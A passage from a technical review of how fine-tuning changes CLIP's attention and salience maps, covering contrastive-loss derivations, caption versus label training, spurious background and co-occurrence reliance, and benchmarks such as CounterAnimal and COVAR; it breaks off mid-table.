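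Even if we knew which object receives the attention, we would know only part of what the model learned. Liao, Bao and Cao (*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, 2026) fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP's image encoder on class labels, using the fixed text vectors of the class names as targets. They tested five combinations of model and dataset, with datasets that included flowers, aircraft and satellite images. They then restored some of the weights to their original values, or kept only some of the changes, and measured accuracy again.

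Restoring the query and key matrices, which help set the attention weights, to their values before fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points. Keeping only the changes to those matrices recovered 13% to 35% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Keeping only the changes to the value and output matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, recovered 43% to 87%, and keeping only those to the feed-forward networks recovered 68% to 99%. The shares add up to more than 100% because different changes can correct the same mistakes.

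These results suggest that fine-tuning can teach CLIP much without relying on new query and key matrices. Attention weights may still have been important, because they also depend on the tokens from earlier layers. Restoring the matrices in layer 12 doesn't restore that layer's old attention map if layer 11's output has changed. But a map of attention weights could still miss much of what the model learned, since it leaves out the value vectors.

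Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets and birds, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and examined how the value and output matrices changed. The main directions in these matrices hardly moved, but most of the small changes matched concepts from the new task, such as "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" after training on pets. A language model judged whether the concepts were relevant, so the exact share of matching changes is less certain than the general pattern. These changes could let the patches give the class token new information about breeds even where its attention stayed much the same.

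### Captions first, then class labels

Researchers can tell whether a map has moved towards an object only if they know where the object is. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond used bird outlines to compare training on captions with training on labels. They started with two copies of a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, rather than CLIP, and gave each copy a different first stage of training on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species.

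One copy learned to name the species. The other passed its image information to GPT-2, a language model, which learned to produce captions such as "this bird has a yellow belly". The researchers kept most of GPT-2's weights fixed, so much of the learning had to happen in the image encoder. In the second stage, both copies trained on species labels in the same way and reached similar final accuracy, 85.7% for the copy trained only on labels and 84.7% for the one that started with captions.

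Kibria and Lafond made maps with attention rollout and with a version of it that also uses gradients. A lower background share and a higher emphasis on body parts mean that more of the map falls on the bird.

| Measure | Labels, then labels | Captions, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| Background share, rollout | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| Background share, with gradients | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Emphasis on body parts, rollout | 1.10 | 1.11 |
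| Emphasis on body parts, with gradients | 1.13 | 1.22 |

The emphasis score divides the map's average value around marked points, such as the beak and wing, by its average value on the rest of the bird. The copy that started with captions did better on both measures, though more than half of its map still fell on the background.

The captions may explain some of the difference, because they described the bird but not its surroundings. However, the background share also fell when Kibria and Lafond repeated the experiment on Pets, where the captions described both the animal and the scene. With gradients, it fell from 0.528 to 0.479. On a larger encoder trained on the birds, the difference almost disappeared with rollout (0.687 and 0.680) but remained clear with gradients.

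The evidence that captions made the maps more faithful is weaker. Kibria and Lafond covered patches in order of importance and measured the model's confidence in the right species. With the gradient maps, that confidence averaged 0.176 for the copy trained only on labels and 0.133 for the one that started with captions. They take the lower figure to mean that the second copy depends more on the regions its map highlights.

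But that copy also lost more confidence when they covered the least important patches first. Its average was 0.705, compared with 0.772 for the other copy. It may be more sensitive to any missing patches. Covering patches in a random order would have helped distinguish this general sensitivity from a real difference in the maps.

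## Why can a fine-tuned model attend to objects other than the caption's subject?

No published study seems to isolate how fine-tuning changes the weight CLIP gives to a caption's subject and to the other objects in a picture. Such a study would need maps of the same images before and after training, with every object marked, and would have to vary only the training captions. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests several possible causes.

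Extra weight on another object is reasonable if the caption names it. If the caption is just "a dog", a score that depends on a frisbee will be too low for images of dogs without one.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

One possible cause follows from the loss, by derivation rather than experiment. The derivation covers only the image-to-text half of the loss, which compares one image with all the captions in a batch, and it ignores the step that scales vectors to length one.

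Let v be the image vector, t₁ the vector of its true caption and τ the temperature. The model gives each caption j a probability p_j, and the loss for this image is −log p₁. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(t_1-\sum_j p_j\,t_j\Big)$$

Training therefore pushes v towards the true caption and away from the probability-weighted average of the captions in the batch. Any feature that is equally present in all the captions cancels out.

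Suppose the vectors have just three features, for dog, frisbee and sofa. The true caption is "a dog with a frisbee" and its only rival is "a dog on a sofa":

$$t_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0),\qquad t_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,1),\qquad v=(1,\,0.2,\,0)$$

The image vector represents the dog strongly and the frisbee weakly. With a temperature of 0.1, the true caption gets a probability of 0.80, and the push on v is

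$$\frac{1-p_1}{\tau}\,(t_1-t_2)\approx(0,\;1.38,\;-1.38)$$

The dog gets no push, although it is the subject of both captions, while the frisbee gets a positive one. If thirty rival captions each mention a dog and a different second object, the true caption's probability falls to 0.12 and the push on the frisbee rises to 6.2.

The result reverses if the rival caption is "a cat with a frisbee" and a cat feature replaces the sofa feature. The frisbee now cancels, and the dog gains, though only by about 0.006 because this image's strong dog feature already gives the true caption a probability above 0.999. If the image vector had a dog feature of 0.2 and a frisbee feature of 1, the dog would gain 1.38.

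In the first example, scaling the vectors to length one, as CLIP does, would slightly reduce the dog's component. The push would become about (−0.27, 1.33, −1.39), because a larger frisbee component leaves less of the fixed length for the dog's. SigLIP computes its loss separately for each image-caption pair, so a subject shared by several captions need not cancel out.

The derivation concerns features of the image vector, not attention weights. The encoder could strengthen the frisbee feature by attending more to the frisbee's patches or by changing the information it takes from them. Only the first change would appear on a raw attention map.

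If the rival captions in a batch affect which objects the model attends to, fine-tuning on images that share a subject should increase the weight on the objects that differ between them. Fine-tuning on images of different subjects with the same object should instead increase the weight on the subjects. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of CLIP on the same image-caption pairs, with batches grouped by subject for one copy and mixed at random for the other. Any consistent difference between the two copies' maps would then come from the rival captions.

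### Evidence from artificial clues

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related idea by printing a number on each training image, adding the same number to its captions, and fine-tuning CLIP on COCO and Flickr30k.

When every image had its own number, the fine-tuned model matched numbered test images and captions perfectly. Without the numbers, it did worse than CLIP had before fine-tuning. When all the pairs had the same number, the results didn't change. Like the dog that every caption mentions, a number shared by every pair can't help tell the pairs apart.

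Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions didn't harm CLIP either, so the damage came from having the same number on both. The more distinct numbers Bleeker and colleagues used, the worse the model did without the numbers. These results support the derivation, but the case is extreme, because a number that identifies its pair perfectly is a much better clue than a frisbee, which may appear in many pictures.

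### Captions that name several objects

Word order may also affect how much weight a model gives each object. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) tested how well CLIP and SigLIP models find an image from a detailed caption. Adding up to five copies of "This is a photo." before the caption made every model worse, although the sentence carries no information and the whole text still fitted within the models' input limit. The paper concludes that the text encoders favour early words. In "a frisbee flies towards a dog", the frisbee might therefore get more weight than it would at the end of the caption. However, the test measured search results rather than the weight on each object, and it didn't involve fine-tuning.

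Some captions describe a whole scene. For "a picnic", the blanket, basket and food are all evidence, and none is clearly the subject. *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* (2022) compared attention in VinVL, a captioning model, before and after fine-tuning on scene descriptions. In 100 sampled images, attention was concentrated on a few parts of the input before fine-tuning and more evenly spread afterwards. More even attention seems sensible for describing scenes, but CLIP may change differently because it is a dual encoder and VinVL isn't.

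Fine-tuning can also narrow a model's attention. In *Dual Modality Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Pre-Trained Model* (2022), the original CLIP's last-layer attention often covered several objects. After the researchers trained extra input vectors for both encoders on class labels, attention concentrated more on the labelled object. The evidence is a set of example maps, including some failures, but it shows that tuning doesn't always spread attention more widely.

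### When attending to more objects was the aim

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) aims to make CLIP use every object that a caption counts. The paper argues that ordinary training does little to teach this, because the nouns are usually enough to identify the right caption. Training rarely contrasts a picture of three dogs with a caption about six dogs.

They therefore wrote such rivals automatically. For each image in a special training set, they replaced the number in the caption with a wrong one and added a loss that compared only the two versions:

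$$L_{\text{count}}=-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot t}}{e^{v\cdot t}+e^{v\cdot t'}}$$

Here t is the true caption and t′ is the caption with the wrong number. Both captions contain the word "dogs", so only the number distinguishes them. The researchers also kept CLIP's usual loss and drew 1/32 of each batch from the counting set.

Their test, CountBench, has 540 images, and for each one the model chooses among captions with the numbers two to ten. Fine-tuning with the new loss raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 31.67% to 75.93%, while fine-tuning on the same counting set without that loss raised it to only 44.26%. This is good evidence that rival captions affect what a model learns from the same pictures, although the test measured counting rather than how much weight the model puts on a caption's subject.

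The researchers then made GAME maps. The original CLIP mostly highlighted one of the counted objects, while the fine-tuned model highlighted them all. The researchers also paired a picture of five stars with captions that gave the wrong number. The fine-tuned model concentrated on the stars only when the caption said "five", so it hadn't just learned to highlight everything. The original model highlighted all the kinds of object in the picture. These maps are only examples, but they are consistent with the improvement in accuracy, and the wider attention was useful in this case.

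### Objects that usually occur together

Photographs of pacifiers often include babies. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, found that a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder recognized 100% of ImageNet's pacifiers when there was a baby in the picture, but only 30.8% when there wasn't. The model similarly relied on cans to recognize can openers and on hands to recognize erasers.

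A fine-tuned model may have inherited its reliance on other objects from the original CLIP. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) found that the original CLIP's last-layer Grad-CAM maps often fell on the background instead of the bird. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, an untuned model's map for "motorcycle" includes the rider.

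Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet model to distinguish pacifiers from water bottles, using the ordinary contrastive loss. Accuracy on images of pacifiers without babies rose to 91.7%. Yet in their example maps, the fine-tuned model still focused on the baby's face when a baby was present. The test set had only 50 images per category, but the result suggests that a model can highlight an object even when it can classify the image without it.

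They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the land birds are on land and 95% of the water birds are on water, so the background is a strong clue to the type of bird. The table shows the results for the group on which each original model did worst, before and after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning.

| Encoder and group | Accuracy, before | After | Map score, before | After |
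|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, land birds on water | 44.9% | 77.1% | 0.479 | 0.128 |
| ViT-L/14, water birds on land | 34.0% | 89.7% | 0.551 | 0.697 |

The map score compares how much two Grad-CAM maps overlap the bird's box. If a is the overlap for the right class's map and b is the overlap for the wrong class's map, the score is a/(a + b). A score of 0.5 means both maps overlap the box equally. At a score of 0.128, the wrong class's map overlaps it nearly seven times as much as the right one's.

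This comes close to a direct comparison before and after fine-tuning. The ResNet model became much more accurate on its hardest group, but its map for the right class matched the bird less well. The vision transformer improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues used accuracy on the hardest group to decide when to stop training. Without that choice, the models might have depended more on the background.

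Fine-tuning changed only the final projections and left both encoders fixed. The changes in the maps must therefore come from how the score used the image encoder's features, since the encoder itself still attended to the same places.

### Labels that context can predict

A class label normally names one object, but a model can lower its training loss by using any clue that predicts the label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether fine-tuned models give right answers for the wrong reasons. They tested two CLIP models, plus ALBEF and BLIP, on ImageNet, Caltech-101, Stanford Dogs and the CUB-200 bird dataset.

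They compared the original models with three kinds of training on class labels. Linear probing keeps the image encoder fixed and trains only a new classifier. Standard fine-tuning trains the encoder too. FLCP ("Finetune Like CLIP Pretrain") keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and turns class names into captions.

For each test image, Wang and colleagues made a GAME map for the correct class. They called the evidence valid if at least half of the map's total value fell on the marked object. Their two metrics are

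$$\text{Prediction trustworthiness}=\frac{RR}{RR+RW},\qquad \text{Inference reliability}=\frac{RR}{RR+WR}$$

RR is the number of right predictions with valid evidence, RW the number of right predictions with invalid evidence, and WR the number of wrong predictions with valid evidence. The first metric is the share of right predictions that had valid evidence. The second is the share of predictions with valid evidence that were right. The table gives averages over the four models and four datasets, in percent.

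| Method | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.74 | 71.26 | 56.65 |
| Linear probing | 72.50 | 64.78 | 75.67 |
| FLCP | 80.99 | 67.95 | 81.71 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.63 | 67.01 | 83.52 |

After fine-tuning, models were right more often when their maps fell on the object, but a larger share of their right answers had maps that fell mostly elsewhere. In one example, the map for a hat spread to the person wearing it and to the background. Trustworthiness, the share of right answers with maps mostly on the object, fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons with the original models. Wang and colleagues attribute the eight exceptions to the low initial accuracy of ALBEF and BLIP on birds, but five of them involve CLIP, which was much more accurate before fine-tuning.

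They suggest that training favors whatever evidence most easily lowers the loss, whether or not that evidence is valid. This is plausible and fits the experiment with printed numbers. But they didn't vary how well the context predicted the label, so their results can't establish the cause.

The results also don't clearly support the prediction about shared subjects. Across the models and training methods, trustworthiness fell by an average of 5.3 points on ImageNet, where the subjects vary widely, and by 3.2 points on Stanford Dogs, where every picture shows a dog. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the labels never name a second object.

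### Did the model change, or only the map?

The trustworthiness metric counts only right answers, and fine-tuning produces more of them. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, standard fine-tuning lowered trustworthiness from 87.1% to 83.0%. Combining the published percentages gives the shares of all test images:

| Share of all images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid evidence | 55.1% | 67.4% |
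| Right answer, invalid evidence | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| Valid evidence, right or wrong answer | 83.1% | 80.9% |

The number of right answers with valid evidence rose by more than the number with invalid evidence. The share of maps that lay mostly on the object dropped by only 2.1 points, about half the drop in trustworthiness. Much of the drop in trustworthiness therefore reflects which images the model newly got right.

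Linear probing can't change the encoder's attention weights, yet it lowered trustworthiness by 6.4 points on the same model and dataset, more than standard fine-tuning did. The maps changed because they explained a new classifier's output instead of a match with a caption. The classifier may well use more context, but the encoder doesn't attend to that context any more than before.

The choice of map matters even more. Wang and colleagues repeated one experiment, with CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, using maps made only from the gradient of the attention weights. Before fine-tuning, the model's trustworthiness was 74.8% with these maps and 89.4% with GAME. This 14.6-point gap is larger than the effect of any fine-tuning method in the experiment. With both kinds of map, trustworthiness fell after fine-tuning, so the direction of the change seems reliable, but its size depends on the map.

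A fair comparison of maps from before and after fine-tuning would use the same images, caption, mapping method and kind of score. If any of these differs, a new bright spot on the frisbee may come from that difference rather than from training.

### Why caption training can still improve grounding

Wang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Moeller and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on captions placed more of a word's attribution on the right object. The content of the captions likely explains the difference. The contrastive loss can't explain it, because FLCP uses that loss too.

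A COCO caption usually describes several visible things, and the ones that distinguish it from the other captions vary from batch to batch, so the model benefits from learning which region goes with "dog" and which with "frisbee". When the captions are class names, the model only has to separate the classes, and it can use any part of the picture that helps. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* gives some support to this explanation, since training on captions before labels reduced the share of the map that fell on the background. But that experiment trained a model to write captions, which isn't a contrastive task.

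The two studies also measured different things. Moeller and colleagues compared each word with its own object, whereas Wang and colleagues made one map for the whole class label and then considered only some of the predictions. Fine-tuning could therefore improve grounding, by strengthening the link between "frisbee" and the frisbee, while also making the frisbee matter more to the overall score, even though it isn't the caption's subject.

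One way to test this explanation is to train the same CLIP model on the same images twice, once with full captions and once with class names. Both sets of measurements could then use the same maps.

### Following a mask instead of the text

A model can also learn to attend to objects other than the caption's subject through training on region masks. Alpha-CLIP lets a user mark part of an image with a mask, which enters the image encoder as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Its developers fine-tuned the encoder on millions of marked regions with matching descriptions.

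*LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the mask doesn't match the text. In one example, the text was "Man in USA T-shirt" but the mask covered a pizza, and Alpha-CLIP's map moved to the pizza. This is unsurprising if the mask and the text nearly always agreed during training, because the model would have seen few examples that taught it to ignore a mask.

Dinh-Duc and colleagues' own method, LAS-CLIP, leaves all of CLIP's weights fixed. A small trained network turns the mask into a table B, which the model adds to the query-key products in the last three layers:

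$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+B\right)V$$

B depends on both the tokens and the mask, and each attention head has its own table. With the mask on the pizza, LAS-CLIP's map stayed closer to the man. On a set of 919 ImageNet categories with correct masks, LAS-CLIP's ViT-B/16 version reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for Alpha-CLIP and 66.5% for the original CLIP.

The researchers also distorted the masks until their overlap with the correct ones was only about 0.30. LAS-CLIP lost less accuracy than Alpha-CLIP when the masks were too large (by 2.0 percentage points) or in the wrong place (by 1.7 points). The two models lost about the same amount when the masks were too small.

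Dinh-Duc and colleagues conclude that Alpha-CLIP depends too much on the mask. That may be true, but a user who marks the pizza might want to know whether the pizza matches the text. The model would then be right to attend to the pizza, as long as it gave a low matching score. A high score for a caption about the man when only the pizza is marked would be a clearer failure. The maps alone don't show which of these happened.

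### How to tell useful attention from a shortcut

For a named object, the simplest test changes both the picture and the caption. An editor removes the frisbee from the photograph, and CLIP scores both versions with "a dog with a frisbee" and with "a dog". These invented scores show two possible results:

| Model | Caption | With frisbee | Without frisbee | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "a dog with a frisbee" | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
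| A | "a dog" | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| B | "a dog with a frisbee" | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| B | "a dog" | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Model A uses the frisbee only when the caption mentions it, while Model B also relies on it for captions that leave it out. Their maps for the longer caption, which mentions the frisbee, could look the same. Repeating the test on CLIP before fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning caused Model B's reliance on the frisbee or CLIP already had it.

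Yang and colleagues use a version of this test that doesn't require editing. An object detector lists the other objects in each picture, and the researchers compare the model's accuracy on pictures with and without each one:

$$\delta=\text{accuracy with the object}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

A large difference suggests that the model relies on the baby, but pictures with and without babies may differ in other ways, such as the size of the pacifier. A person also has to judge whether the clue is legitimate. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that may recognize taxis less well when they aren't yellow. Yellow is part of what many people mean by a taxi, while a baby isn't part of a pacifier.

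### Matching phrases with regions

If the ordinary loss neglects a shared subject, one remedy is to train each object's phrase separately. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) uses noun phrases from ordinary captions in two extra training objectives, which avoids the need to write wrong captions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*, go further and match each phrase with a region of the image. Their method, SFF-CLIP, needs no boxes or outlines for training. It works as follows:

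1. Extract up to five nouns or adjective-noun phrases from the caption, such as "dog" and "black car".
2. Make a Grad-ECLIP map for each phrase.
3. Use the map to weight the patches' vectors, and add them up to get one vector for the region.
4. Train the model to match each region with its own phrase and not with the other phrases in the batch.

If H is the map for phrase t and f_i is the vector of patch i, the region's vector is

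$$r_t=\sum_i H_{ti}\,f_i$$

The patch vectors come from a final layer without attention, much as in MaskCLIP. The total loss also includes CLIP's usual comparison of whole images with whole captions.

Because "dog" now has its own term in the loss, training can increase the model's attention to the dog even when the ordinary loss does not. This may cause a problem in datasets where captions share a subject, because the new loss, as written, treats phrases from other captions as mismatches, and these could include "dog" from another caption.

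Some phrases don't correspond to anything visible. For the caption "Beer and bananas are prepared for dinner on Tuesday", the maps peaked at 0.2092 for "bananas", 0.1147 for "beer", 0.0356 for "dinner" and 0.0167 for "Tuesday". Zhao and colleagues use these peak values to give poor matches less weight. Accuracy at naming the contents of COCO boxes was 57.8% with this weighting and 39.5% without it, compared with 41.4% for the original model.

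Their main experiment fine-tuned EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP, on COCO images and captions. They trained the control model on the same data with only the ordinary image-caption loss.

| Test | Original | Ordinary loss | SFF-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in COCO boxes | 41.4% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Naming outlined objects in COCO | 30.6% | 33.4% | 52.1% |
| Naming objects in ADE20K boxes | 18.6% | 20.1% | 29.4% |
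| Finding the right Flickr30k image | 73.6% | 76.9% | 77.4% |

The control shows that extra training on captions explains only a small part of the improvement. SFF-CLIP also kept its ability to match whole images with captions. CLIPSelf, an earlier method for improving how the model handles image regions, reached 60.9% on the COCO boxes but found the right Flickr30k image only 52.3% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' example maps for "car" and "tree", SFF-CLIP had fewer false matches in the background than the other models.

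These tests use the patch vectors, while the ordinary matching score uses the class token. They show that SFF-CLIP represents regions better, but not that its score for a whole caption depends more on the subject. The new loss also treats "dog" and "frisbee" alike, so it doesn't train the model to favour the subject over another named object. An object that the caption doesn't name has no matching phrase, so the loss could reduce the model's reliance on it only indirectly.

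## What do the maps show when the model relies on the wrong part of the image?

CLIP sometimes matches a picture with a caption because of an object that usually appears beside the named one, or because of the background. It can also overlook an object because it isn't near the middle of the picture. Researchers have used salience maps to study all three problems, usually together with tests that change the picture.

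### Objects that usually appear together

Moeller and colleagues collected cases in which CLIP linked a word to the wrong part of the image. Using their word-by-patch attributions on COCO, they selected objects for which less than 20% of the word's positive attribution fell inside the object's bounding box. They found about 200 such image-caption pairs for each of three models (OpenAI's, one trained on LAION and one trained on DFN). They looked through the pairs and sorted them into five categories, shown here with invented examples.

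| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenes whose objects usually appear together | In a bathroom, "sink" matches the toilet |
| Attribution that spills over the edge of the box | "Frisbee" matches the frisbee and a ring of grass around it |
| Covered or partly visible objects | A table hides most of a chair, and "chair" matches the table |
| Misidentified objects | "Dog" matches a sheep |
| Difficult or unusual scenes | "Umbrella" matches nothing in particular in a picture of an upturned umbrella full of plants |

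The first category, which included sports fields, bathrooms and offices, made up about half the failures in all three models. Moeller and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may not train CLIP to tell apart objects that often appear together. If nearly every training picture with a sink also shows a toilet, the model can match "sink" with either one and still find the right caption. They propose adding training examples, possibly synthetic ones, that target these combinations.

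It would help to know how common such scenes are among the pairs that CLIP handled well, because COCO has many kitchens, bathrooms and sports fields. If half of all its pairs came from such scenes, half the failures would too, even if these scenes were no harder than others.

The 20% limit also makes small objects more likely to count as failures. Suppose a frisbee's box covers four patches and the attribution for "frisbee" spreads evenly over a block of 25 patches that includes them. Only 16% of the attribution is inside the box, so this counts as a failure even though the map highlights the frisbee. Moeller and colleagues regard this kind of spillover as only a slight disagreement with the human-drawn boxes.

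### A correct answer based on the background

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly labels a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, but the map highlights the water around the bird. They made the map with CCI, their method of hiding clusters of patches and measuring the drop in the matching score. The prediction would still count as correct in an accuracy test.

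Two other results suggest that CLIP does rely on the water, as the map indicates. When Agarwal and colleagues edited water ouzels onto other backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy on them fell by more than 50 percentage points. They also put 33 kinds of object on the same set of backgrounds and recorded CLIP's most frequent answers for each background. "Water ouzel" was among the most frequent answers for a rocky shore with waves.

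Correct answers like this one may be fairly common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GAME maps fell mostly outside the object for about 13% of the images in ImageNet that the original CLIP ViT-B/16 classified correctly.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A common way to test whether a model relies on the background is to compare its accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset to do this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy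 background in a hard group. The easy group has 7,174 photographs and the hard group has 5,926.

This model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models had the same problem, usually to a lesser degree. Overall accuracy fell by 30.2 points for the model used to choose the groups, 23.5 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 15.1 for its ViT-L/14. The first drop is probably inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups for their effect on that model.

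The groups may differ in more than background. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or in a different pose from one in flight. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) checked this by cutting out the animal, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

More than half the gap therefore remained without any background. The background may account for less than the other 6.5 points, since enlarging the animal could also have helped. Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose the cutout, which a real user couldn't do, but a method that didn't need the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points.

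### Sorting errors with maps

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to estimate how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make a CCI map for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted.
2. Use GroundedSAM, a program that outlines objects from a text prompt, to divide the picture into foreground and background.
3. Measure how much the map overlaps each part, and call the error foreground-driven or background-driven accordingly.
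4. For each foreground-driven error, ask the language model GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look similar. If they do, count the error as a fine-grained confusion.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the results were as follows. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Dataset | Background-driven | Fine-grained confusion | Other foreground-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
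| CounterAnimal | 6.7% | 60.4% | 32.9% |

These are shares of the errors, not of all images. In one background-driven error, CLIP labelled a picture "croquet ball" because of a grassy field. In a typical fine-grained confusion, it labelled a chimpanzee "siamang", another ape, although the map correctly focused on the face.

On CounterAnimal, the model misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group, but background-driven errors made up nearly the same share of each group's errors (6.2% and 7.3%). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not reliably measure how much CLIP depends on the background.

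These shares depend on several choices, including the prompt for GroundedSAM. It contained the class name and the words "foreground objects", so the foreground also includes objects other than the labelled one. In one ImageNet picture, CLIP's attention went to a bucket instead of the labelled object. According to the supplement, the prompt was meant to put such distractors in the foreground. A low share of background-driven errors therefore doesn't mean that CLIP focused on the labelled object.

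The way overlap is measured can also affect how an error is classified. Agarwal and colleagues use intersection over union, the same formula used for mask overlap in the localisation tests. Suppose a dog fills 40 of an image's 196 patches, and the map highlights 30 of the dog's patches and 40 background patches. The overlap is 30/80 = 0.38 with the dog and 40/186 = 0.22 with the background. If the larger overlap decides the category, this error is classified as foreground-driven, even though most of the highlighted patches are background.

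The result also depends on the method used to make the map. On misclassified pictures from Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on artificial backgrounds, an average of 0.164 of the attention in CCI's maps fell on the background, compared with 0.042 for TextSpan, an earlier method. Agarwal and colleagues take the difference as evidence that CCI is better at detecting reliance on the background, but a higher figure alone doesn't show that CCI is more accurate. Deletion tests on the same pictures would be better evidence.

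GPT-4o received only the names of the two classes, not the picture, so it could judge whether siamangs and chimpanzees generally look alike, but not whether the resemblance caused a particular error. If the model confused the two because a branch hid the ape's face, the error would still count as a fine-grained confusion. Agarwal and colleagues had people rate the maps and the edited pictures, but don't report a similar check of GPT-4o's answers.

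### Changing the background of the same object

Agarwal and colleagues created COVAR (Controlled Variants) to separate the background from other differences. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects. They then used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object on 20 backgrounds, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 pictures. Finally, they made 11 more versions of each picture, with changes such as a smaller object, a different viewpoint or a flipped image, for a total of 396,000.

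Changing the background of the photographs lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 points. Accuracy barely changed for the chimpanzee, sea anemone and warplane classes, but it fell by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels.

The backgrounds also drew CLIP towards particular wrong answers. Its most frequent answers for pictures with a railway track were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". COVAR contains no bullet trains or freight cars, so those two answers were always wrong.

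The editing may account for part of the drop. The 41 people who rated how well the edits preserved the object gave an average of 4.86 out of 5, so serious damage to the objects was probably rare. But every object appears on every background, including unlikely combinations such as a great white shark in a living room. CLIP may do badly on such a picture partly because it looks unlike a photograph.

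### How can accuracy fall so much with so few background-driven errors?

CLIP got 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds wrong, but only 15.6% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 7.5% of these pictures, which is less than a third of the 23.78-point drop in accuracy.

The two results are compatible because a familiar background can support the right answer. When it disappears, CLIP may choose a similar-looking animal, and the map for that wrong answer will fall on the animal. In this invented example, the score for each label is the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from its surroundings, and a living room contributes nothing to either label:

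| | "Water ouzel" | A similar bird |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the bird | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Contribution of the water | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Score beside a stream | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Score in a living room | 0.20 | 0.22 |

CLIP labels the bird correctly beside the stream but incorrectly in the living room, so changing the background caused the error. But the wrong label's score comes entirely from the bird, so Agarwal and colleagues' procedure would record the error as a fine-grained confusion. The procedure detects errors where the background leads the model to the wrong class, but it misses errors where the model fails because the usual background is missing.

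The same problem could explain a disagreement about CounterAnimal. By Agarwal and colleagues' figures, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two groups. Rubinstein and colleagues closed 6.5 points of a similar gap by removing the background and enlarging the animal. They used a larger model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that using maps to count background-driven errors underestimates the effect of the background.

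Researchers could catch more of these cases by also making maps for the correct class, before and after changing the background. In the invented example, the map for "water ouzel" beside the stream would show that the score depended partly on the water.

### Comparing 18 models

Agarwal and colleagues ran 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP on COVAR, and the table shows seven of them. The fourth column is the share of pictures the model got wrong multiplied by the share of those errors driven by the background. For the last two columns, an image generator added more scenery around the object, which made the object smaller in the picture.

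| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of all pictures | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
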